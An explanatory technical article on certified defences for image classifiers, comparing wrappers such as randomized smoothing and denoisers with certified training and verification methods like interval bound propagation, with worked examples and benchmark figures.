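# Certified defences for models that are already trained: wrappers compared with retraining

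## What a certificate proves, and what it means to leave a model unchanged

A certified defence protects a machine-learning model with a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no attack of a stated kind can change the model's answer. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, often invisible changes to a picture can make an otherwise accurate classifier misclassify it.

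Certified defences fall into two groups. In certified training, developers train the model so that it is easier to prove things about its behaviour. In the second group, they put a wrapper around a finished model, called the base model. The wrapper works only on the model's inputs and outputs, for example by adding noise, hiding part of the picture or taking a vote, and leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. The choice between the two matters most to someone who already has a good model, trained in the ordinary way for accuracy, and does not want to retrain it.

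### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) notes that modern classifiers often fall to nearly 0% accuracy under such changes of length 0.5, measured as Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 1.0 could move one pixel through its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

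A threat model is the exact set of changes that the attacker may make, and every proof assumes one. Three threat models recur in this field.

- The L2 ball of radius ε contains every picture whose Euclidean distance from the original is at most ε. The attacker may spend this budget on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.
- The L-infinity ball of radius ε limits each pixel value separately. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may shift every value in the picture by up to 8 steps, but none by 9.
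- The adversarial patch is a bounded region that the attacker may fill with any pixels at all. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, study mainly one square patch that can sit anywhere in the picture, with a defender who knows a safe upper estimate of its size. An attacker can print such a patch and stick it on a real object.

These sets differ enough that a proof against one attacker does not automatically hold against another. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small images in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by the L-infinity limit of 8/255 moves the picture an L2 distance of about 1.7, far outside an L2 ball of radius 0.5. Yet that ball contains changes to a single pixel that the L-infinity limit forbids. A patch covering 2% of a picture can break both limits.

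In all three cases, researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights and the details of the defence. If the defence uses random noise, however, the attacker must not know what noise the defender will draw when the input arrives.

### From surviving attacks to having a proof

Many defences are empirical, meaning they withstand the attacks that people have tried. The most successful of these, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Cohen and colleagues note that one usually cannot tell whether a given prediction is robust. One knows only that a particular attack failed, and stronger attacks later defeated many of the defences in the literature.

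A certificate applies to one input at a time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines it as a yes-or-no rule. If the rule returns "yes" for an input x at radius r, the model gives the same answer on every input within r of x. If it returns "no", the input may be vulnerable, or the proof method may have been too weak to prove otherwise.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a certification method sound if everything it certifies is truly robust, and complete if it certifies everything that is truly robust. A method can trivially be sound by certifying nothing, or complete by certifying everything. They also point out that an attack search that reports "robust" whenever it finds no attack is complete but not sound, which fairly describes empirical testing.

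A certified defence has to be sound. Completeness is desirable, but the exact problem is NP-complete for standard networks, and all known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case. Most practical methods are therefore incomplete. Some also accept a small, fixed probability of error, commonly 0.1%. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) calls these methods probabilistic and the others deterministic.

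A proof that is sound in exact arithmetic can fail on a computer, because computers round numbers. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0 while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about the ideal network need not hold for the deployed one, and they build networks whose behaviour changes with the hardware or the order of operations without verifiers detecting it. Rounding inside the proof tool is a separate problem. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) contains a network with just two tiny weights for which an existing certifier computed a sensitivity of zero, which would mean that no change of input could affect the output. In fact, the network's answer changes when the input crosses zero.

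Such errors also occur outside toy cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest of proof tools that awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the thirteen tools still had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample. The winner had one such result, and the tool in fourth place had 94. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of cases that the leading tools settled, but they are a reason to treat a reported proof as conditional on the software being correct.

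### How certified accuracy is counted

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable but not that it is correct, so the usual measures need labelled test data. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated attack size.

For example, a model might be tested on ten labelled pictures against an attacker limited to L2 changes of 0.5. The model classifies eight correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. The proof method certifies six pictures. Five of these are classified correctly, and on the sixth the model gives a wrong answer that no allowed change can alter, so certified accuracy is 50%. An attack program then makes the model misclassify two of the three correct pictures that have no certificate, which leaves accuracy under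 that attack at 60%. The model's true accuracy against the worst possible attacker is either 50% or 60%, depending on whether an allowed change could make it misclassify the third.

On ImageNet, a difficult test set with 1,000 classes, Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained certificates for 70.06% of pictures at an L2 radius of 0.14. Certified accuracy was only 56.08%, because the other certificates covered wrong predictions that were certified not to change. Ladner and colleagues list a network, trained specially for certification on CIFAR-10, with 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy against L-infinity changes of 2/255. The leading proof tool had not decided a further 6.58% of cases after 1,000 seconds each. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 had 57.19% clean and 35.49% certified accuracy, so a certified accuracy figure means very little without its threat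 model and attack size.

Some certification procedures cannot be run on new inputs because they need the true label. Xiang and colleagues therefore run theirs on test sets and treat the result as an estimate of robustness in use, not as a guarantee for any individual picture. Other certificates need no label and can be computed for each input as it arrives. If an incoming picture is certified at L2 radius r, and the attacker moved it by at most r, then the original would have received the same answer.

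### Three families of proof

The first family bounds the network's outputs. Li and colleagues define the task as finding the minimum lead that the correct class has over each rival class, across all inputs the attacker could produce. If all these leads are above zero, the attacker cannot change the answer. Since the exact minimum is hard to find, most methods compute a guaranteed lower bound on it, for instance by passing lower and upper bounds for every neuron through the network (interval bound propagation). A loose bound can then be tightened by splitting the problem. The common ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones, so a tool can treat these as two simpler cases and keep splitting until each case is settled or time runs out. The best tools in the 2026 competition all worked roughly this way. Such proofs are deterministic, but they need full access to the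 weights and a method suited to the architecture.

The second family uses voting under random noise, and its main method is randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change by the attacker can shift the vote only a little, so a large enough majority guarantees that the answer stays the same. The proof uses only the model's answers, so the model can be a black box of any size. However, the proof is probabilistic, and it applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the model.

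The third family of defences votes over masked copies of the image and is suited to patch attacks. The defender masks one part of the image at a time, using a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it lies. The attacker cannot influence the model's answer on that copy. The defender doesn't know which copy it is, so PatchCleanser applies a second round of masks to expose answers that depend on the patch. The method is deterministic and again works with any classifier.

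### Randomized smoothing in full

Let f be any classifier and σ the strength of the noise. The smoothed classifier g is defined by

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest,

where the noise is Gaussian: an independent, bell-shaped random number with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Write pA for the probability of the most common class under noise, or any lower bound on it, and pB for the probability of the runner-up, or any upper bound on it. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class for every input within L2 distance R of x, where

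R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

This holds because moving the picture by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies too, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues use an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics to find the worst case. Among all classifiers that give class A the share pA at x, the one that loses A's votes fastest along the direction of δ splits the input space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) after a move of length d. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These two shares are equal exactly when d = R.

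Suppose that σ = 0.5, that pA is at least 0.9 and that pB is at most 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, and

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

An attacker who moves the picture by 0.5 can lower class A's share from 0.9 to about 0.61 at worst, so class A still wins. If the attacker moves it by 0.64, the worst case is a tie.

The formula is tight, meaning that for any move longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares at x would change its smoothed answer. Nobody can therefore certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, although a particular network may well be more robust than its certificate guarantees.

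No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues first guesses the winning class from a small sample, 100 noisy copies in most of their experiments. It then draws a new, much larger sample, typically 100,000 copies, and computes a lower confidence bound on that class's share. It uses this bound for pA and one minus the bound for pB, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains and returns no answer. In the example, about 90,300 votes out of 100,000 are enough to state with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.9. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate. Sampling also limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies supports no more than about 3.8σ. A separate procedure predicts the class without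 giving a radius. It needs far fewer copies and abstains when the vote is too close.

R grows with σ, but more noise also hides the picture from the classifier and lowers pA. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with clean accuracy of 67%. With σ = 1.0, they certified 12% of pictures at radius 3.0, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

These figures come from networks that the researchers trained on noisy pictures. The theorem holds for any classifier f, however it was trained, but there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained only on clean pictures to recognise noisy ones, and a valid certificate with a tiny pA is useless. Researchers therefore need to make the classifier work under noise, and they differ in how much of the system they are willing to change to do so.

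### Degrees of leaving a model unchanged

The options form a scale, from adding only ready-made parts to building a new model.

| Degree | What someone trains for the defence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No weights at all | Carlini and colleagues: a public denoiser (552 million weights) in front of a public classifier (305 million) |
| A separate component | A denoiser, with the classifier fixed | Salman and colleagues |
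| A small adapter | A few added weights inside the classifier | Jang and colleagues: 0.9 million, beside a classifier of 87 million |
| The base model, fine-tuned | The classifier's own weights, from their existing values | A variant by Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 |
| The model, from scratch | All weights, from a random start | Cohen and colleagues |

A denoiser is a model that removes noise from pictures. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, introduced the idea of training one to remove the added noise before a picture reaches a fixed classifier. They intended it for companies that sell image classification as an online service and do not want to maintain a second, robust model, and for customers of those services, who cannot see the weights. Carlini and colleagues later replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made image generator. "Nothing" in the first row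 means that nothing was trained specifically for the defence. Other people had already trained both the generator and the classifier, using extra data that most of the competing methods did not use.

Adapters are harder to classify. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique called LoRA. A layer that multiplied its input x by a weight matrix W now computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. W stays the same and the adapter can be removed, but with the adapter in place the classifier computes a different function, and installing it requires access to the classifier's internals, so it is not a wrapper in the strict sense. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) trains LoRA and two similar kinds of adapter directly on noisy pictures, without a denoiser. It also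 describes a version for models available only as a service, in which a small separate network queries the model to learn a pattern to add to the picture. The paper presents this version as a form of fine-tuning, but it belongs in the second row because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

Papers use "off-the-shelf" for several of these degrees, so the label does little to distinguish them. Salman and colleagues apply it to a classifier that they leave fixed, although they train a new denoiser for every noise level. In their comparison, Carlini and colleagues mark that approach as only half off-the-shelf and their own, which uses a ready-made denoiser and classifier, as fully so. Jang and colleagues use the term in their title but adapt the classifier. Certified accuracies reported under the same label may therefore involve quite different amounts of training and access.

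Even at the first degree, where every weight stays the same, the certificate applies to the whole pipeline of noise, denoiser, classifier and vote, not to the base model. Salman and colleagues say that their guarantee holds for the combination of denoiser and classifier, not for the original classifier. The pipeline's answers also differ from the base model's when there is no attack. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used reaches 88.6% accuracy on its own. Inside the pipeline, clean accuracy was 82.8%, and certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 was 71.1%. Anyone who calls the base model directly gets the higher accuracy but no protection. If the service owner updates the classifier or the defender swaps the denoiser, the old certificates no longer apply, because they were proofs about a different function.

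## Why an ordinarily trained network yields almost no certificate

If a wrapper's certificate applies only to the whole pipeline, an alternative is to certify the base model as it stands. Proof tools for this exist, but at the attack sizes that matter they usually prove very little about a naturally trained network, meaning one trained only for accuracy. The network may be fragile, in which case there is no robustness to prove, or it may be robust on a given input but the proof method is too weak to show it.

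### Fragile inputs and unproved ones

A sound method cannot certify an input for which an attack exists, so a model's certified accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under attack. Carlini and colleagues report nearly 0% accuracy under attacks of L2 size 0.5, so even a perfect proof tool would have almost nothing to certify at that size. Raising this limit requires changing the weights or adding something around the network.

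The second reason matters more for small attacks, where many inputs have neither a certificate nor a known attack, and it is hard to tell which of these are safe. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" that a network still classified as an eight after a strong attack with 200 steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search then found a picture within the same limits that the network classified as a two.

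The 2026 contest of proof tools offers some evidence on how often each reason applies. Ladner and colleagues describe one of its benchmarks as three road-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly reduced to +1 or −1. They mention no training for robustness, and the most accurate of the three labels 96.45% of German road signs correctly. The proposers chose three pictures per network and five L-infinity limits from 1 to 15, presumably in pixel steps, which makes 45 cases. None of the thirteen tools proved any of them. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples in 36 cases, so at least 80% of the failures were due to fragility. It left the other nine undecided. The sample is small, the networks are of an unusual kind, and only three tools settled any case.

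A second benchmark has nine small networks, three trained in the standard way and six with methods meant to make verification easier. With a time limit of about 30 seconds per case, the best tools proved 25 of 180 cases, found counterexamples in 127 and left 28 unresolved. The published totals do not give separate results for the three standard networks. Across all nine, the tools proved fewer than one case in seven, even though six had been trained with those methods.

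Proofs are much easier to obtain when the threat model allows only tiny changes. Another benchmark in the same contest tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or by 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases, on networks with up to 7.4 million weights. These certificates are valid, but they cover changes too small to give much reassurance against an attacker.

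### Interval bound propagation, step by step

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to bound a network's outputs under L-infinity attacks of size ε, and it shows how a robust network can fail to get a certificate.

1. Start with a box around the input x. Its centre is x and its radius is ε in every direction, so each input value lies between x − ε and x + ε.
2. At a layer that computes Wx + b, multiply the centre by W and add b. Multiply the radius by |W|, which is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value.
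3. At a ReLU, turn the centre and radius back into a lower and an upper bound, and apply the ReLU to each. A neuron between −1 and 3 becomes one between 0 and 3.
4. Repeat until the last layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every rival's score, the input has a certificate.

Gowal and colleagues estimate that computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model on one input. That is very little computation for a proof that covers infinitely many inputs, but they also say the bounds can be quite weak for general networks.

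A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show why. Let

W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and W2 = [1, 1],

with no biases and a ReLU after the first layer. Take the input (3, 0) and ε = 1. The hidden neurons compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Both have centre 3 and radius 2, so both lie between 1 and 5, and the ReLU leaves them as they are. The output adds them. Its centre is 6 and its radius, according to IBP, is 4, so it should lie between 2 and 10.

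In fact the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1. Since x1 lies between 2 and 4, the output lies between 4 and 8. The true radius is 2ε, half the 4ε given by the layer-by-layer bound. Suppose the network predicts "class A" whenever the output exceeds 3. No attacker can change that prediction, but IBP cannot certify it because its lower bound on the output is 2.

The error comes from treating the hidden neurons as independent. The first reaches its minimum of 1 only when x2 = −1, and the second reaches its minimum of 1 only when x2 = +1, so no single input minimises both. Each interval is correct, but the intervals don't capture how the neurons vary together.

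Part of this loss is easy to avoid at the last layer. Suppose one hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 4, the correct class scores h and its rival scores h − 1. Bounding the two scores separately gives intervals of 0 to 4 and −1 to 3, which allow the rival to win by 3, even though the correct class always leads by exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last layer with the subtraction of one score from the other and bound the lead directly, a shortcut that is not available for the earlier layers.

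### Why the bounds get worse in larger networks

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, work out the size of this error exactly for deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers without ReLUs. For an L-layer network with weight matrices W1 to WL, the smallest box that contains all possible outputs has radius

|WL ··· W2 W1| ε,

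while IBP gives

|WL| ··· |W2| |W1| ε.

The two formulas differ only in when they take the absolute value. The first lets positive and negative terms cancel before taking it, while the second removes the sign of every weight first, so nothing cancels. In the small network above, the two routes from x2 to the output cancel, so W2W1 = [2, 0], but |W2||W1| = [2, 2].

They call the ratio of the two radii the propagation tightness. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are nearly useless. The example has a tightness of 0.5.

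For IBP to be exact on a two-layer linear network, all paths from a given input to a given output must contribute with the same sign. If the two layers together amount to a 10 × 10 matrix with no zeros, one can freely choose the signs of at most 19 of its 100 entries, for example those in one row and one column, and these determine the signs of the other 81. Training for accuracy does nothing to encourage this structure.

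Random weights do not have this property. Before training, weights are typically random numbers centred on zero. A sum of n such terms with mixed signs grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. The tightness of a two-layer linear network with n neurons in the middle is therefore roughly 1.25/√n. Mao and colleagues give about 0.056 for 500 neurons, so the IBP interval is on average about 18 times too wide. With ReLUs, the tightness is larger by a factor of about √2 because roughly half the neurons are off.

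Adding depth loosens the intervals much more than adding width, because the errors multiply across layers. Mao and colleagues prove that tightness at the start of training is at most the two-layer value raised to half the number of layers, rounded down. For six layers with at least 500 neurons each, this bound is 0.056³, about 0.00018, so the intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide. The theorem covers linear networks, but in their experiments on ReLU networks, tightness also fell slowly with width and exponentially with depth.

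Training could in principle repair this, depending on the kind. In a ReLU network, tightness varies from input to input, and Mao and colleagues measure it for very small boxes around each one. Among the methods they compared on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training, which uses attacked images but no interval bounds, left tightness at 0.001 for attacks of 2/255 and 0.007 for 8/255. Training on IBP bounds raised it to 0.803 and 0.977 respectively.

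The comparison does not include a naturally trained network, but a second experiment used adversarial training with attack sizes from 0.05 down to 0.00001. Adversarial training barely influenced tightness across this range, and training with the smallest attacks should be close to natural training. Naturally trained networks therefore probably have very low tightness too, though the experiments did not measure this directly.

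Suppose a network is safe on some picture against L-infinity changes of up to 2/255 and behaves roughly linearly over that range. With a tightness of 0.001, IBP could certify the picture only against changes up to about a thousandth of that size, or 1/500 of a single pixel step. Stored pixels change in whole steps, so the certificate doesn't cover any change an attacker could make to an image file.

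Low tightness, however, limits IBP but not every proof method. Mao and colleagues also list a network, trained without IBP bounds, whose tightness is only 0.009 at 2/255, yet a more precise verifier certified 60.7% of the test images.

### Tighter bounds

More precise methods keep track of some of the relations between neurons. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replace each ReLU with a set of linear inequalities. Suppose that a neuron's input a is known to lie between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive. Its output z must then satisfy

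z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

These describe a triangle that contains the bent line of the true ReLU. If ℓ and u have the same sign, no triangle is needed, because the neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Every layer is now linear, so finding the smallest possible lead of the correct class over a rival becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

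Solving such a program for every picture and every rival class would take too long, since it has as many variables as the network has neurons. Wong and Kolter instead use its dual, a companion problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid lower bound on the lead. The dual has almost the same form as the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training, so one such pass gives a bound. They compute each neuron's ℓ and u the same way, one layer at a time.

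On the small network above, this method correctly certifies the input. Both hidden neurons stay positive, so the description is exact and the output lies between 4 and 8.

The problem comes from unstable neurons, whose possible inputs include both negative and positive values. If a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows an output of up to 0.5 when the input is 0, although a real ReLU would output 0. The proof then has to account for combinations of neuron values that no image can produce. Loose bounds in one layer also make more neurons in the next layer look unstable, which loosens the bounds further.

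Still, Wong and Kolter's bounds were typically many orders of magnitude tighter than those from a simpler technique, which calculates a limit on how much each layer can stretch distances and then combines the limits.

How easy a network is to verify depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on the function it computes. One benchmark in the 2026 contest uses Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons but the same output for every input. The rewritten network is exactly as robust as the original but harder to verify. Of 120 cases covering both original and rewritten networks, the two best tools settled all 120, while the tool placed third overall settled 94. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for attacks and computes linear bounds but never splits a neuron into cases, settled 52.

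### What exact verifiers can settle

An exact verifier removes the looseness by splitting unstable neurons into their off and on cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. In the main track of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, which splits neurons this way, proved 1,982 properties, while SuperSimple, which doesn't, proved 544.

Certification is difficult because the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the attack sizes that researchers usually study. But the largest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has 230,000 hidden neurons, so 1% would be 2,300 unstable neurons and, in the worst case, 2^2300 cases. Good tools avoid checking nearly all of these individually by finding bounds that settle whole groups at once, but no known method can do this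 on every network.

One benchmark in the contest shows why verification is hard in theory by encoding 3-SAT problems as questions about small ReLU networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables, and each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check a clause that needs a, b or c to be true, because ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when all three are false and 0 otherwise. Two more neurons per variable can detect values strictly between 0 and 1, which the formula does not allow. The formula can then be true exactly when some input gives the network a particular output. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

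This concerns the worst case and how difficulty grows. Four tools in the contest solved all 100 of these puzzles, which have up to 100 variables. Tools have also become much better at verifying realistic small networks. The contest includes a well-known set of questions about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each of which has 300 neurons and five inputs. The original verification took from seconds to days per question, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question.

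Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, but the contest's versions have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, because their proposers shrank them to make verification possible. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues defended has 305 million weights, about 4,000 times as many. The proposers also trained the small transformers mainly with adversarial training and set the attack size at just 1/255. They removed the pictures on which an attack succeeded and those that were easy to prove. α,β-CROWN found proofs for 123 of the remaining 200, each within 100 seconds.

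Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result calls for some caution. The proposers warn that this set may not expose unsound tools, because it contains hardly any pictures with known attacks. ACT also had ten results elsewhere in the contest that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample.

Size alone does not rule out a proof. The largest network in the contest is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its cases. The attacker may change a single pixel in some cases and all 150,528 pixel values in others. Ladner and colleagues do not state how far each value may move, so the result does not show that VGG-16 is certifiable at the attack sizes used elsewhere in the field. Proofs probably remain feasible in a very large network if the allowed changes leave few neurons unstable. The time limits average 20 minutes per case, which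 might be acceptable for an occasional audit but not for a service that has to answer requests.

Exact tools sometimes run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report on six such networks, each tested on 10,000 pictures with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Of the 60,000 cases, 2,994 ran out of time, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

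In two of the six networks, some certificates are also missing for the second reason, which is that the answer is robust but has no proof. Both are CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of 2/255, and one is a wider version of the other.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

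The certified figures do not show which network withstands attacks better. The wider one looks less robust by these figures, but if every undecided case were safe, it would reach 74.61%, against 72.62% for the narrower one.

The older exact methods were even slower. Gowal and colleagues turned each picture into a mixed-integer program, in which a 0 or 1 marks each unstable neuron as off or on, and gave a commercial solver ten minutes. If that failed, they tried a linear program, and if that failed too, they counted the picture as attackable. At ten minutes each, a test set of 10,000 pictures could take up to 69 days on one machine. In 2017, Wong and Kolter judged that exact solvers seemed too difficult to scale even to medium-sized networks. The latest methods can handle much larger networks, but not ones as large as the models that companies deploy.

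For a naturally trained model, the larger obstacle is the network's own fragility. An exact verifier with unlimited time would settle every undecided input, but where the network is fragile it would return a counterexample rather than a certificate.

### Why smoothing an unmodified classifier also fails

Randomized smoothing avoids loose bounds because it uses only the model's predictions. It can also work when the base model is fragile, because the majority vote over noisy copies of the input is a different, more stable function. But a useful certificate needs a large majority for the right class.

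By the radius formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), a certificate for an L2 radius of 0.5 requires the classifier to give the same answer on about

- 98% of noisy copies if σ = 0.25,
- 84% if σ = 0.5,
- 69% if σ = 1.0.

Even the weakest of these noise levels changes an image substantially. With σ = 0.25, a typical pixel value moves by about 64 of its 255 steps. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so the noise has an L2 length of about 0.25 × √150,528, or 97. The classifier therefore has to withstand random changes nearly 200 times longer than the attack, which has a length of 0.5. It can do so because random noise, unlike an attack, is not particularly likely to push it towards a wrong answer.

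Salman and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on clean ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-110 trained only on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and fed noisy pictures directly to both. The table compares their certified accuracy with that of networks of the same design trained on noisy pictures.

| L2 radius | ImageNet, unmodified | ImageNet, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
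|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 52% | 3% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 45% | 0% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 39% | 0% | 21% |

At a radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the unmodified network reached 7% and the noise-trained one 59%.

The smoothed classifiers' accuracy on unattacked pictures explains these numbers. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the smoothed version of the unmodified network classified only 12% of these pictures correctly, against 70% for the noise-trained one. At radius 1.0, which calls for more noise, the smoothed version of the unmodified network had an accuracy of 0%.

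The 7% on CIFAR-10 is no evidence that the network recognised the pictures. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy there was 10%, and a program that gave every picture the same answer would also score 10%, because the test set has ten equally common classes. That program's certified accuracy would be 10% at any radius, since no attack could change its answer. The 7% may therefore come from a network that gives much the same answer to anything noisy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, guessing would score about 0.1%, so the 12% there does show some recognition.

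Both networks are small by current standards. A larger model trained on far more varied pictures may well lose less accuracy under noise, but we can't tell how much less from the 2020 baselines. Testing a model takes little compute. Anyone with access to it can add noise to a few hundred labelled pictures and count how often the answer stays correct, which gives a rough idea of pA before attempting certification.

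## What it costs to train a model for its certificate

Ordinary training leaves a network fragile and hard to verify, so a developer who wants certificates can train it differently from the start. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* notes that deterministic certificates usually depend on such training.

### Minimising an upper bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss L(f(x), y), a number that is small when the network f scores the correct class y well above its rivals on input x. Under attack, what matters is the worst-case loss, the largest loss that an attacker can cause:

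L*(x, y) = the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x.

Computing the worst-case loss exactly is as hard as exact verification, so developers train on an estimate. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss at the point it finds, x_adv. The attack may miss the worst point, so this estimate can be too low but never too high.

Certified training uses a proof method instead. Let m be the guaranteed lower bounds on the correct class's lead over each rival. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, note that common loss functions depend only on these leads and rise when a lead shrinks. Replacing the true leads with their lower bounds can therefore only raise the loss, which gives

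L(f(x_adv), y) ≤ L*(x, y) ≤ L(−m, y),

where L(−m, y) is the loss computed as if every lead had its lowest guaranteed value. Certified training in its basic form minimises this upper bound.

We can calculate the size of these terms for the small network used earlier to show why interval bound propagation (IBP) is loose. The network predicts class A when its output exceeds 3, so A's lead is the output minus 3. With two classes, the standard cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)).

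| Case | Output | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6 | 3 | 0.05 |
| A weak attack | 5 | 2 | 0.13 |
| The true worst case | 4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| The IBP bound | 2 | −1 | 1.31 |

Training can lower the last figure by making the network more robust or by tightening the bound. It tightens the bound by adjusting the weights so that fewer terms of opposite sign cancel. This restricts which functions the network can compute, which is probably a large part of why accuracy falls.

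At the start of training, bounds for the full attack size would be far too loose to be useful. Developers therefore begin with ε = 0, where the upper bound equals the ordinary loss, and raise ε slowly. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared the main methods under equal conditions. On CIFAR-10 they spent 80 of 160 epochs (passes through the training set) on this increase for attacks of 2/255, and 120 of 240 for 8/255. Some earlier methods also moved gradually from one loss to the other, by minimising

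(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound

while κ rose from 0 to 0.5 or 1. Later work dropped this step and instead scales the initial weights so that the bounds grow steadily from layer to layer.

### Why the loosest bounds often train best

On a fixed network, tighter bounds certify more inputs, so one would expect them to work better for training too. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) with five kinds of bound. They measured each bound's tightness on a naturally trained network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against attack size, so a higher score means a tighter bound.

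| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified at L-infinity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bounds | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox's bounds are provably tighter than IBP's on every network, so with the same weights, hBox certifies every picture that IBP certifies. The best weights for hBox must therefore certify at least as many pictures as the best weights for IBP, but training failed to find them. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds make optimisation harder, and they identify two properties that cause this.

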